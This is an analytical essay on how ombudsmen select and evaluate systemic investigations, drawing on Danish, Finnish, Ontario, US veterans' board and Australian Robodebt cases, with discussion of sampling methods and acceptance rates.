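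Two of the questions favour errors that people already know about over hidden ones. One is how many complaints the office has received and whether they reveal a pattern. The other is whether the issue is of significant public concern, for example because of media attention. Another question is whether an investigation could lead to significant recommendations for change. That is sensible for an office with few staff, but it steers investigations towards faults that already seem to have a remedy.

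The IOI intends its rule of thumb, "big enough to matter, small enough to win", as advice about scope, but it could also skew which faults ombudsmen investigate. An ombudsman who took "win" literally would prefer faults that are easy to prove, such as delay, which investigators can establish from the dates on letters. Biased judgement can be harder to prove, because investigators may need to compare hundreds of similar cases.

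In Northern Ireland, NIPSO must first have the reasonable suspicion that the law requires. The issue must then meet at least one of three tests: it is of public interest, it affects a number of people or a particular group, or investigating it could improve public services. Almost any serious problem would pass one of these, so the ombudsman chooses mainly by applying the final condition, which is that the investigation must be, in the ombudsman's view, the best and most proportionate use of the office's resources.

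NIPSO's list of possible sources for investigations includes both a pattern of complaints and "a lack of complaints". This allows the ombudsman to investigate errors that nobody reports. It also means that either a high or a low number of complaints can support an investigation, as in Bennett's reasoning about Welsh council reviews.

The Danish ombudsman uses looser criteria, mainly investigating matters of fundamental public importance, possible serious errors, and issues important for citizens' legal rights. He also chooses general themes each year for the divisions responsible for monitoring visits, children and tax. With a yearly theme, the office can examine a subject even if nobody has recently complained or written about it.

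Published criteria let outsiders judge whether an office had a good reason to open each investigation. To judge whether it chose well, they would also need to know which topics it considered and rejected.

### How the Danish office prepares its inquiries

The Danish Taxation Division opened in January 2017 with 11 legal case officers, and one of its main aims was to find systemic errors. Two of its senior staff, Louise Vadheim Guldberg and Lise Puggaard, describe its first year in the Danish Parliamentary Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2017* (2018). They believed that general investigations were the best way to uncover such errors, but they still needed some idea of what to look for, which committees of tax lawyers and auditors often supplied.

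One committee told the division that the tax administration was demanding information from people named in the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies. This might have infringed the right of suspects not to incriminate themselves, so the division asked the tax administration a series of questions. Lawyers and auditors also objected that the National Tax Tribunal was refusing to hold hearings. The ombudsman asked the tribunal to start recording the cases in which it considered a request for a hearing, so that he could use the records to decide whether there was a problem to follow up. This was slower than opening a full inquiry at once, but it would give him a count of requests to compare with the lawyers' impressions.

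Some of the reported problems were harder to pursue. An authority cannot hand over all the cases in which its letters were confusing, because it does not file cases that way. The division instead reviewed 30 appeal cases "selected broadly" from different fields of tax. The problems it found largely matched those that outsiders had reported and earlier complaints had suggested.

That match is some evidence that the lawyers and auditors were reliable guides. But the reviewers already knew what these outsiders had said, and paid particular attention to one of their concerns, whether officials had properly considered taxpayers' arguments. They might have found different problems if they had read the files without knowing this. They also did not try to identify every error. Even if the 30 files had been a random sample, the reviewers would have had a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault at least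 once only if it affected about 10 per cent of cases or more.

Also in 2017, the Danish ombudsman set up a working group to strengthen the office's own-initiative work. The group recommended a more structured approach to the work before an investigation opens, and consultation with interested parties at that stage. It reasoned that an office with limited staff should normally launch an investigation only when it is very likely to uncover problems. The final report of the OPRAS project, a University of Glasgow study of how ombudsmen can help refugees and asylum seekers, describes the group's advice within a wider discussion of method.

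The project found that ombudsman offices tended to have well-developed manuals for investigating complaints but much less guidance on own-initiative investigations. Participants suggested that some of these investigations need the methods of social science more than those of law, and perhaps staff with different skills. A lawyer used to deciding individual disputes may have no training in sampling. But the participants did not want ombudsmen to become researchers, because they thought the particular value of an ombudsman's findings came from investigating in detail how a problem had affected individuals.

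This evidence is fairly thin. The researchers surveyed the IOI's members and received 34 usable responses, about 14 per cent of the membership. They also interviewed seven of the offices that replied and held a discussion among ombudsmen and academics from seven countries. They did not compare the quality of investigations. Still, the finding fits the IOI's earlier survey, in which most offices said they used the same procedures for own-initiative investigations as for any other.

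### Finland's 87 per cent

The Danish group's advice should produce a high success rate, like the one in Finland. According to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Over 7,000 complaints received by Parliamentary Ombudsman* (2026), the Finnish office resolved 53 own-initiative investigations in 2025, and 46 of them (87 per cent) led to measures, such as a reprimand. Of the 7,036 complaints it resolved, 741 (11 per cent) led to measures, so own-initiative investigations were about eight times as likely to do so.

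Most of this gap probably comes from how cases enter the two groups. The office must answer every complaint, however weak, but it chooses its own-initiative investigations. Sometimes it already knows about the fault before it opens an investigation, either from an inspection, as with the ferry cells, or because staff noticed a second error in a complaint file. These faults still appear in the figures as findings of own-initiative investigations.

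Selecting stronger complaints could raise the success rate without making investigators any better at detecting errors. Of the 7,036 complaints, 741 deserved some measure. Suppose the staff could have read them all quickly and investigated only the 53 that looked strongest. If they had judged well, all 53 could have come from the 741, and the office would have reported a success rate of 100 per cent.

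The rate also varies. In 2023, 27 own-initiative investigations led to measures, as did 900 of 6,876 complaints (13 per cent), according to the Parliamentary Ombudsman of Finland's *Parliamentary Ombudsman received over 7000 complaints in 2023* (2024). The office did not say how many own-initiative investigations it resolved, but its combined rate of 13.40 per cent for the two kinds of case implies that it resolved about 42, so roughly two-thirds led to measures. This estimate relies on provisional figures, and with so few cases, a handful of different results would change it noticeably.

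Complaints also helped direct some of the successful investigations. Finnish cases about foreign nationals rose from 117 in 2024 to 392 in 2025, and more than half of them concerned delays at the Finnish Immigration Service. Deputy-Ombudsman Mikko Sarja issued reprimands in individual complaints and also investigated more generally on his own initiative. If one of those own-initiative investigations led to measures, it would count towards the 87 per cent, even though complainants had pointed to the delays.

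A fairer comparison would count the staff hours behind each result and the number of people it helped. Own-initiative work might do very well on the second measure, but the Finnish figures do not cover either measure.

A very high success rate can be a sign that an office is too cautious. Suppose it must choose between two inquiries that need the same staff. The first has a 90 per cent chance of confirming a fault that affects 1,000 people, and the second has a 30 per cent chance of confirming one that affects 20,000. On average, the first would find 900 affected people and the second 6,000. The second is therefore the better choice for finding as much harm as possible, but an ombudsman who wanted a good success rate would choose the first.

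### Random checks at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals

Ombudsmen can avoid biased selection by choosing files at random. An American appeals board did this for years, and researchers were able to test whether the practice reduced errors.

The Board of Veterans' Appeals decides appeals from veterans who dispute a decision about their benefits, usually disability benefits. Veterans who lose can go to a federal court, which may "remand" the case, or send it back for the Board to reconsider. In 1998 the Board set up a quality review programme to catch errors before decisions took effect. A team of full-time lawyers reviewed a random 5 to 10 per cent of the judges' draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could then correct the draft.

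Because the Board chose drafts for review at random, the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have differed only in the review. If review removed errors, veterans should have appealed less often in the reviewed cases, or the court should have remanded fewer of them. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, compared the two groups using records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016 and found no appreciable effect on appeals or remands. Their estimates were precise, so a lack of data does not explain the result.

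They concluded from the Board's internal records that the programme was probably ineffective "by design". The Board used the same reviews to calculate an accuracy rate, which it reported to Congress and the public as between 91 and 95 per cent. Each recorded error lowered this rate, so the Board had a reason to define errors narrowly. Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019) reports that the Board counted errors in an extremely deferential way. When veterans appealed decisions in which reviewers had found no error, the court still remanded nearly three-quarters of the cases.

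That last figure does not mean that three-quarters of the approved decisions were wrong, because veterans and their lawyers choose which decisions to take to court, and presumably choose the weaker ones. The court may also remand a correct decision because the Board explained it badly. The comparison between reviewed and unreviewed cases is much stronger evidence, because cases were randomly assigned to the two groups.

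The explanation is less certain than the result because it depends on interpreting internal documents. One of the researchers, David Ames, used to run the Board's quality review office and knew the programme well, but before the study he had already begun to suspect that "our work was not benefiting veterans". Random selection protects the main comparison from his opinion, but his opinion could have influenced how the documents were interpreted.

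The study tested whether reviewing a draft improved that draft. If judges wrote every decision more carefully because any decision might be reviewed, reviewed and unreviewed decisions would both improve, and the comparison could miss that benefit. A large benefit of this kind seems unlikely, given how many decisions the court kept sending back.

The Board chose its files fairly but judged them by a standard that let many errors through, so the study does not show that random samples are bad at detecting errors. An ombudsman who applied the same standard to a perfect sample would also conclude that nearly all the decisions were sound.

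### Why a precise figure can still be wrong

The Board's later record shows how little a good sample can guarantee. Elizabeth Curda of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, told a House subcommittee about it in 2023. According to Curda (2023), in *VA Disability Benefits*, the Board was drawing about 137 draft decisions a month from appeals under its older rules and 164 from appeals under its newer ones. It assumed that about 90 per cent of decisions were accurate, and wanted a monthly estimate within 5 percentage points of the true rate. The standard formula for the margin of error, at a 95 per cent level of confidence, gives this for 137 decisions:

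1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 137) ≈ 0.05

Over a year, the margin of error shrinks to about 1.5 percentage points. But it covers only the chance that the sample contains unusually many or few bad decisions, not errors that the reviewers see and decline to count. The Board's reviewers recorded only "undebatable" errors, and the chief and most of the team had to agree on each one. Meanwhile, the court was remanding about 80 per cent of the Board decisions that veterans appealed.

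The Board also had no written procedure for calculating its accuracy rate, and it had lost some of the data. Curda's office could not verify the rate for two of the four years it examined.

Other American agencies have had more success. Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, a draft report for a federal body that advises on administrative procedure, describe how the Social Security Administration used quality reviews to find questions that its judges kept getting wrong. Some of the mistakes came from ambiguities in the agency's policy, which it then clarified. Ray had been a senior official there, and the report has no randomised test like the one at the veterans' board. Still, the example suggests that reviews are more useful when agencies use them to find the causes of repeated errors than when they mainly produce a single accuracy rate.

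In the early 1980s, the same agency's "Bellmon Review" at first singled out judges who were especially likely to award benefits. Such a sample can reveal wrong awards, but it contains few of the wrong refusals made by stricter judges. The review led to lawsuits and a political backlash that eventually ended the programme.

Relying on appeals creates the opposite problem, because usually only people who have been refused can appeal. Many of them don't, because they lack money, a lawyer or the confidence to continue. Ho, Marcus and Ray cite the veterans' study, in which reviewers found errors about as often in cases that nobody appealed as in cases overall. Because these reviewers missed so much, the finding is only suggestive, but it does not support the idea that people who don't appeal have received better decisions.

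The veterans' board looked better when its reviewers found few errors. An ombudsman has the advantage of checking somebody else's work, but may have the opposite incentive, because an ombudsman who has spent two years on an inquiry looks better if it finds many errors.

### Measuring how common an error is

To show how common an error is, an ombudsman needs a random sample that includes unchallenged decisions. But a simple random sample can waste time on routine cases that rarely go wrong, so Ho, Marcus and Ray describe "stratified" sampling, in which investigators group cases by type and read more of those from types where they expect errors.

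The investigators must then correct for having done so. Suppose, with invented figures, that an authority makes 10,000 decisions, of which 1,000 concern mental illness. An ombudsman reads 100 files on mental illness and finds 20 with a fault, then reads 100 of the other 9,000 and finds 5. The sample contains 25 faulty files out of 200, or 12.5 per cent, but mental illness makes up half of the sample and only a tenth of the authority's work. The estimate for all the decisions is:

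(0.1 × 20%) + (0.9 × 5%) = 6.5%

The ombudsman would also need to define the error before reading the files, and have two people judge some of the files separately. If the two often disagree, the definition is too vague for the count to mean much. The veterans' board suggests a further check, comparing the reviewers' judgements with those of somebody independent. If a court or tribunal overturns decisions the reviewers approved as often as decisions they never read, the reviewers are probably missing errors.

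In the IOI's survey, most of the offices that answered the question published the results of own-initiative investigations, usually on their websites. Two said that whether they published depended on the case and on the result the ombudsman was seeking. This can be reasonable, for example if an authority will correct a fault more readily in private. But if offices leave out investigations that found little, readers of the published reports will think faults are more common than they are.

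The Danish office may close an investigation without contacting the authority, or after the authority has answered its questions. In 2017 it kept a public list of its pending own-initiative investigations on tax. If an ombudsman lists every investigation when it opens and records how each one ends, readers can see how many found nothing. Participants in the OPRAS project thought that publishing an inquiry that does not lead to criticism can also show that the office is balanced and draw attention to good practice.

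All this would tell the ombudsman how common an error is in the programme under investigation, but not how common such errors are across government, since the ombudsman would have chosen that programme, probably because something seemed wrong with it. To find out, the office would have to pick some programmes at random. The requirement of reasonable suspicion in Northern Ireland and Wales appears to rule this out. Denmark's ombudsman could do it, perhaps by choosing one of each year's themes at random, but he would have to accept that some of those inquiries would find nothing wrong.

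## Whether systemic findings change what authorities do

Ombudsmen often judge their influence by how many of their recommendations authorities accept. But an authority may accept a recommendation and not carry it out. Or it may carry it out, for example by issuing new guidance, and keep making the same mistake because its staff ignore the guidance. So it helps to ask separately whether the authority accepted the recommendation, whether it carried it out, and whether the error then became rarer.

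### Ontario's record

Paul Dubé's office published 22 investigation reports containing 620 recommendations during his term as Ontario's ombudsman, from 2016 to 2026. In his final report, Dubé writes that the office's recommendations are "almost always accepted and implemented". Both the figures and this assessment come from the office itself, and the assessment doesn't separate acceptance from implementation.

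In *Ombudsman Strategies for Getting to Yes and Beyond*, Ontario Ombudsman Paul Dubé (2017) says that public bodies had accepted and implemented more than 95 per cent of the recommendations from his office's systemic investigations since 2005. The only significant exceptions concerned the province's police watchdog, where the recommendations needed new legislation.

Some of his own examples suggest that the 95 per cent probably includes many recommendations that authorities had accepted but not finished carrying out. After a 2013 report on prison guards' use of excessive force, the ministry responsible for jails committed to all 45 recommendations, but by April 2017 it had implemented 38 (84 per cent). Another ministry had accepted all 60 recommendations in a 2016 report on adults with developmental disabilities, and the office was still checking its progress.

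In its systemic reports, the office requires the authority to send written updates, often every six months, and the lead investigator checks them. After a 2014 report on unlicensed daycare, for instance, the education ministry said it had fully implemented 55 of the 113 recommendations within six months, and investigators verified this.

It is harder to know how much of the change an investigation caused. In its reply to the draft report, the education ministry said it was already addressing 95 of the 113 recommendations. It might have done most of this work anyway, or it may have started because the ombudsman was investigating, and the acceptance rate would be the same either way. Dubé says that public bodies often make changes during an inquiry so that they can point to them when the recommendations arrive.

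Ontario's ombudsman has good evidence of change in one dispute over a cancer drug. The province paid for only 16 cycles of Avastin, whatever the patient's doctor advised. When the ombudsman criticised the limit in 2009, the health ministry refused to lift it, but a new minister did so two months later. By September 2011, 712 patients had received funding that the old rule would have denied them.

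The evidence on prison guards is weaker. Complaints about excessive force fell to 43 in 2015–16, from 79 the year before and more than 350 over the four years before the investigation. Dubé credits the recommendations. Prisoners might also have complained less for other reasons, such as fear of reprisals. The improvement may not have lasted, since Dubé's final report lists use of force among the main causes of the record number of prison cases in 2024–25.

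### Segregation in Ontario's jails

Segregation is Ontario's term for solitary confinement, in which a prisoner is isolated in a cell for at least 22 hours a day. The United Nations regards more than 15 days in these conditions as cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. In 2017, about 560 of the some 8,000 people in Ontario's jails were in segregation on any day, many of them awaiting trial. A jail's superintendent had to review each placement at least every five days, and a regional office had to check any that lasted 30 days.

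The ombudsman's office had known for years that the required reviews of segregation were failing. *Out of Oversight, Out of Mind* (Dubé, 2017) traces the concern to early 2013, when a prisoner complained that he had spent almost three months in segregation without a valid reason. Neither the jail nor the regional office could produce any record of the reviews. Between April 2013 and March 2017 the ombudsman received 827 complaints about segregation, according to *Ministry agrees to address all recommendations for reform* (Ombudsman Ontario, 2017). The ombudsman's office took 15 of the worst cases to senior officials, and in May 2016 it published 28 recommendations. The ministry resolved some individual cases and announced a review of its policy, but complaints kept rising.

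In October 2016 Ontario's chief human rights commissioner visited Thunder Bay Jail and found Adam Capay, a 24-year-old from Lac Seul First Nation who was awaiting trial for murder. He had been in segregation for more than 1,500 days, in a cell with a Plexiglas front and lights that never dimmed. The ministry had told her commission that the province's longest placement was 939 days. Capay was missing from its statistics because the ministry did not know about his placement. The ombudsman had learned from hundreds of complaints that the reviews were failing, but the longest known case was discovered only when the commissioner visited the jail.

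Staff told the ombudsman's investigators that Capay had escaped notice because the ministry lost track of people who moved between jails. The count of days in segregation often restarted after a transfer. The ministry's data listed one man, whom Dubé calls Alex, as having spent 407 days in segregation, counting only from his arrival at his latest jail. When officials looked further back, they counted 1,098 days, though they weren't certain of that total.

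The ombudsman opened a formal investigation in December 2016 and reported the following April. His team found that jails had rarely, if ever, used a computer tool for tracking segregation that had been available to them since at least 2002. One official told the investigators, "We probably tracked livestock better than we do human beings." Since September 2015, senior officials had been supposed to receive a detailed report on anyone who spent 60 days in segregation within a year, but nobody had ever written one.

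Dubé made 32 recommendations. He wanted the ministry to define segregation clearly, count a prisoner's days across transfers and publish the data. He also renewed a 2016 proposal for an independent panel to hold a hearing on every placement within five days.

According to the headline of the office's press release, the ministry had agreed to "address" all the recommendations. In the report, Dubé says that the ministry accepted "the majority" and promised to explore others. Accepting a recommendation would not always have committed the ministry to much. For example, Dubé recommended only that it "carefully consider" the independent panel he had proposed the year before, probably his most ambitious idea, and the ministry could have fully complied without appointing one.

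The ministry was also too quick to count work as finished. It told the ombudsman that the tracking tool, which every jail had begun using in January 2017, had eliminated the loss of data when prisoners moved. In a two-week trial the month before, staff had recorded only 77 per cent of placements correctly in both the tool and the jails' daily reports.

After Capay's case became public, the ministry reviewed the 19 people who had been in segregation for more than a year, and by February 2017 only seven of them were still in segregation. That review began before the ombudsman's formal investigation, so the commissioner's visit and the publicity were probably the main reasons for the change.

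The investigation itself helped a smaller group. One jail had no unit for women who needed protection from other prisoners, so it put them in segregation and kept one of them there for more than six months. When the ombudsman's staff raised this with senior officials, the ministry turned the segregation unit into a protective one, where the women could mix and spend most of the day outside their cells.

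Nine years after the report, the reform is unfinished. Dubé writes in his final report that the ministry accepted many of the recommendations, including a more realistic definition of segregation, but that fully implementing them depended on changes to the law that "remain incomplete years later". Regulations now prohibit jails from segregating people with serious mental illness, but complaints to his office suggest that jails do not always comply.

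It would be hard to establish whether segregation has become rarer, because the ministry had no trustworthy figures from before 2017. Lockdowns add to the difficulty, because understaffed jails now confine people to their cells for long periods, and a prisoner in a lockdown may be almost as isolated as one in segregation. One 2017 recommendation was that the ministry decide whether lockdowns count as segregation.

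This does not necessarily contradict the office's claim about its overall record. The 32 recommendations are about 5 per cent of the 620, so authorities could have carried out nearly 95 per cent of the total even if the ministry had ignored all 32. A simple count also gives a recommendation about data entry the same weight as one about independent hearings.

### Finding a problem and getting someone to fix it

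"My findings will not be news to the Ministry," Dubé wrote in the segregation report. Officials had admitted they could not trust their own data, and the ministry's internal inspectors had recommended in 2015 that it explore using the neglected tracking tool. In 2026 he said the same of his work in general, "We rarely uncover problems that public sector agencies do not already know exist." He argues that public bodies often lack the money or political support to fix the problem, and that an ombudsman's report can help them get both.

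If he is right, the dispute over whether complaints or own-initiative investigations reveal more errors matters less than it seems, because somebody in the authority usually knows about the error already. The ombudsman would then be useful mainly because a published report makes the error harder to ignore.

This may not be true of ombudsmen generally. Ontario's team normally opens a systemic investigation only when it already has clear evidence of a problem, so it is unlikely to find faults that nobody has noticed. Dubé was also addressing public bodies whose cooperation his office needs, and telling them they had spotted the problem first was tactful. In Northern Ireland, the benefits department was reassured by its low number of complaints until Kelly's staff read the files.

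An authority can also "know" about a problem without anyone in it knowing enough to act. Guards at Thunder Bay knew that Capay was in his cell, and the ministry's statisticians knew that their figures were unreliable, but the senior officials who were supposed to hear about long placements did not know about his. An investigator who puts such facts together has discovered something, even if somebody already knew each one.

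Still, several Ontario cases support the idea that publicity forces decisions. In 2015 the ombudsman's office sent the ministry in charge of policing a draft report on how officers should calm people in crisis before using force. The ministry remained non-committal until the day before the report's publication in 2016, when a minister two weeks into the job met Dubé and accepted all 22 recommendations. In 2012 the provincial police responded to a draft report on trauma and suicide among officers with what the ombudsman at the time called a "bureaucratic brushoff". Their commissioner agreed to everything a few days before the ombudsman published the report.

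The timing suggests that the prospect of bad publicity mattered, although the new minister may simply have been more sympathetic than the old one. Publicity also helps explain why authorities accept recommendations much more readily than they carry them out. Promising to act takes little effort and brings good publicity on the day of publication, whereas the work may take years and continue after most journalists have moved on.

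### Why a high acceptance rate can mislead

Some ombudsmen and academics object to measuring success by acceptance rates at all, because an office can raise its rate by asking for less. A government may reject a demanding recommendation at first and adopt it later. In one Irish case, the authorities took eight years to carry out the ombudsman's recommendations, so anyone who checked after two or three years would have recorded a failure.

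Dubé advises ombudsmen to make feasible recommendations and avoid those that need resources "everyone knows do not and likely never will exist". The advice is sensible, but an authority under investigation has an interest in describing expensive changes as impossible, and it sees the recommendations in draft. Dubé says his office rarely revises them at that stage. But it asks officials during the investigation what would be practical, so some ambitious ideas may never reach the draft.

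An acceptance rate can also leave out an office's best work. In 2005 Ontario tested newborn babies for only two genetic disorders, and an estimated 50 babies a year were dying or becoming severely disabled from conditions that wider screening could have detected. The health ministry told the ombudsman that improvements were under way, so he published his findings without formal recommendations and gave the ministry 90 days to report back. The province expanded the programme to 29 tests. The acceptance rate does not include this reform because there was no formal recommendation to accept.

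A better test would be to repeat the original check. Two years after the segregation report, for example, investigators could have drawn a random sample of prisoners, used the jails' logs to work out how long each had spent in segregation, and compared the results with the ministry's database. This would have taken far less work than the first investigation and shown whether the ministry was still losing track of people.

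### Persuasion and compulsion

A court can annul an authority's decision whether or not the authority agrees, while an ombudsman has to persuade it. Hertogh (2001), in *Coercion, Cooperation, and Control*, examined how administrative courts and the national ombudsman affect government policy in the Netherlands, and distinguished coercion from cooperation as styles of control. Ten Berge and Langbroek (2005), in *The surplus value of the ombudsman*, conclude that Dutch ombudsmen are more than a supplement to the courts because they make a distinct contribution to how well government services work. Their conclusion concerns the two institutions' roles and does not establish which does more to reduce errors.

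Hertogh has also argued that ombudsmen should creatively combine their legal powers with informal methods, such as site visits, well-timed press releases and one prominent example that they repeat in the media. Dubé used Capay's case in this way and opened the segregation report with it.

Ontario's jails have faced legal requirements as well as persuasion. In 2013 the ministry settled a human rights claim by a former prisoner, Christina Jahn. The resulting policy allowed a jail to segregate someone with a mental illness only if it could show that every alternative would cause undue hardship. Four years later, the ombudsman's investigators found a man with a severe mental illness naked in a dirty cell, after more than 30 days in segregation. The forms used to review his segregation did not mention his illness and were almost identical from one review to the next.

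Judges have since halted prosecutions or shortened sentences because conditions in Ontario's jails breached constitutional standards. These rulings give individual prisoners a remedy that no ombudsman could order. But Dubé reports that courts are issuing them increasingly often, which suggests that the rulings have not fixed the conditions either.

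## What ombudsmen found when they examined automated decisions

An official who misunderstands a rule will misapply it in the cases they handle, but a computer system programmed with the same misunderstanding will misapply it in every case that meets the rule's conditions. Finding one wrong decision may then be enough to reveal all the others. But an ombudsman who wrongly approves such a system in effect approves every mistake it makes.

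Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversees federal departments, investigated a debt-recovery scheme early, on his own initiative and with hundreds of complaints to guide him. He criticised many of its features but missed its main flaw, which was that it was unlawful.

### How Robodebt produced false debts

The scheme popularly known as "Robodebt" ran from 2015 to 2019. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink programme, used it to find people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. The scheme compared the earnings people had reported to Centrelink with those their employers had reported to the tax office.

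The department had made such comparisons for years. They produced about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, of which staff investigated the 20,000 that looked most serious (Glenn, 2017, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*). A compliance officer asked the person for payslips and, if that failed, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Officers could spread a person's annual earnings evenly over the year only as a last resort, and the department's guidelines warned that the result might be wrong if income had varied.

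Under the new scheme, the department stopped asking employers for records. It wrote to people and asked them to confirm or correct the tax office's figures, which from 2016 they did through an online system. If someone did not reply or left gaps, the system divided their earnings equally among the fortnights in which the employer said they had worked. This method, called averaging, had been a last resort but now became routine. The department expected to check about 783,000 discrepancies in 2016–17, roughly 39 times as many as before.

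Averaging causes false debts because Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Suppose, with invented and simplified rules, that a benefit is worth $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights. She truthfully reports that she is earning nothing and receives $6,500. Her former employer, however, tells the tax office that she worked there all year. The system then calculates:

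Average earnings: $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

Benefit due at that level: $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50 a fortnight

Supposed overpayment: 13 × ($500 − $50) = $5,850

She owes nothing, but the department demands $5,850. Until early 2017, it also automatically added a 10 per cent recovery fee if the person had not responded, which would bring the total to $6,435.

A real complainant, whom the ombudsman called Ms H, had almost this experience. Tax records showed her working for one business throughout 2010–11, though she said she had left in November 2010 and claimed benefits afterwards. The department demanded $5,874.53 but eventually reduced the debt to zero.

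Averaging did little harm to people with steady earnings, and it sometimes understated what a person owed. The people most at risk were casual workers and those who had worked for only part of the year, groups that include many benefit claimants. The system did not use machine learning, and anyone who knew the averaging rule could have predicted which people it would treat wrongly.

### What the ombudsman examined in 2017

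The inquiry was legally an own-initiative investigation but, like the Irish inquiry into nursing homes, it followed a stream of complaints. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023) says the office opened it on 10 January 2017 "in response to a high volume of complaints". In an answer to the Parliament of Australia, the office counted 331 complaints about these debts between November 2016 and March 2017.

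The department sent debt notices under the online system to 126,571 people in 2016. The ombudsman received about one complaint for every 380 of them, although the periods covered by the complaints and the notices only partly overlap. Complaints made to the department itself equalled less than 1 per cent of the number of letters it had sent. Richard Glenn, the acting ombudsman, thought this figure might be misleadingly low, because when someone objected, the department often recalculated the debt without recording a complaint.

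A 2015 pilot of the scheme had already given the department reason to be wary of relying on low numbers of objections. In the pilot, 45 people appealed, about 2 per cent, which was below the normal rate. By the time the department wrote its report on the pilot, reviewers had decided eight of the appeals and changed the decision in seven. Eight cases are very few and most of the changes were slight, but the results gave no reason to think that the debts of people who did not appeal were correct.

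Glenn's staff investigated individual complaints, visited the department, read its documents, and met legal advice services and other watchdogs. The complaints should have caused alarm about the size of the debts. The table lists six people whose debts the department recalculated after they objected.

| Complainant | First debt | Debt after recalculation | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms D | $2,203.24 | $332.21 | Casual work for three employers; could not see how to enter her fortnightly pay |
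| Mr S | $3,777.43 | $0 | Security guard with varying shifts; accepted the annual figure because it was correct |
| Ms H | $5,874.53 | $0 | Tax records showed her in a job that she said she had left |
| Ms G | $2,914.20 | $610.07 | Learned of the debt days before giving birth |
| Ms B | $1,441.64 | $267.51 | Letters went to her parents' address while she was abroad |
| Ms C | $4,386.09 | $507.55 | Casual work for several employers; could not see how to correct the figures |

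The department first demanded $20,597 from these six people and later reduced the total to $1,717, so about 92 per cent of the original amount was not owed. Because all six had complained, their cases cannot show how wrong the average debt was, but they were a strong reason for the ombudsman to investigate that question.

To find out how many debts were too high, someone had to draw a random sample, obtain the payroll records and recalculate each debt. Glenn asked the department whether it had estimated the number, and it had not. He then left the right test to the department he was investigating, suggesting that it check "a sizeable sample" that included people who had never replied to its letters. Even 100 files would have helped. If 20 of those debts had been false, the estimated error rate would have been 20 per cent, give or take about 8 percentage points, which is enough to show that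 the problem affected a great many people.

Glenn instead concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". By that standard, the $5,850 debt in the invented example is accurate too, because the department had only the annual figure and the system divided it correctly.

About 20 per cent of the people who received a first letter turned out to owe nothing, and critics had called this an error rate. Glenn defended the department, pointing out that these people had explained the discrepancy before it raised any debt, and that the proportion had been similar under the old process. He was right, but the figure could not show whether debts were correct for people who did not reply. The system averaged those people's income and sent them a bill, whereas an officer would previously have asked their employer for payroll records.

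Most of the eight recommendations concerned how the department communicated with people and supported them. Several were useful. For example, the first letters omitted the telephone number of the team handling the debts, and the department added it after the ombudsman's staff recommended this. Glenn also advised the department to consider, before expanding the system, how to avoid recovering too much money, but he did not recommend that it stop averaging.

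### The legal question

Glenn nearly identified the fundamental flaw. He explained in his report that the law requires income to be tested fortnight by fortnight, and that tax data normally give only an annual total, without the detail needed for that test. The annual total therefore cannot, by itself, prove what someone earned in a given fortnight. But he did not ask whether the department could lawfully raise a debt without such proof. He wrote that the system's rules "accurately capture the legislative and policy requirements".

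One reason is that officials misled his office. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Officials left this advice out of their reply to the ombudsman's first request for documents. They later supplied it with a new opinion from 2017 that favoured the scheme, and said the 2014 advice had concerned a different proposal.

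A Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found in 2023 that this explanation was false, that the 2017 opinion was wrong, and that its author had written it under pressure. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, then a senior official at the Department of Social Services, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the ombudsman. The report based that finding partly on the omission of the 2014 advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer her for prosecution, because key admissions were inadmissible in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

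Louise Macleod, a former senior assistant ombudsman, told the Royal Commission that she had never seen several of the department's documents, including 2014 emails about the legal problems. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports her saying that the ombudsman would have publicly called for an end to the scheme if the department had supplied that legal advice at the time. Her claim is plausible, but a former official might want to believe this about her own office.

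The office had another reason to doubt the scheme's legality, because it held two conflicting opinions from the same department. It could have asked an independent lawyer which was right. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious to senior ACT public* quotes the Royal Commission's view that the office failed to "confront a fundamental issue in the investigation" when it decided not to seek or recommend outside advice.

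The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) lists further failures by the ombudsman's office. The office left draft text about the scheme's legality out of its published report and did not adequately address whether the debts were accurate. When officials gave plainly incomplete answers, the ombudsman could have used a legal power to compel better ones. His staff also let officials treat the report's contents as negotiable.

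Jason McNamara, a former official at the department, admitted to the Royal Commission that he had tried to influence the ombudsman. InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022) describes evidence that senior staff at the department "effectively co-wrote" the report. An ombudsman's office that shows an authority a draft risks this kind of influence unless it accepts only corrections of factual errors.

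Alan Tudge, the minister responsible at the time, then used the report to defend the scheme, and the Royal Commission concluded that the report had given the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy". An own-initiative investigation that misses a flaw can therefore do more damage than no investigation, because officials can cite it against later complaints.

### How individual challenges exposed the scheme

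On 8 March 2017, a month before Glenn reported, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal correctly ruled in one person's appeal that averaged tax data could not prove that someone had been overpaid. The tribunal member, law professor Terry Carney, told the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records, which it had the power to obtain.

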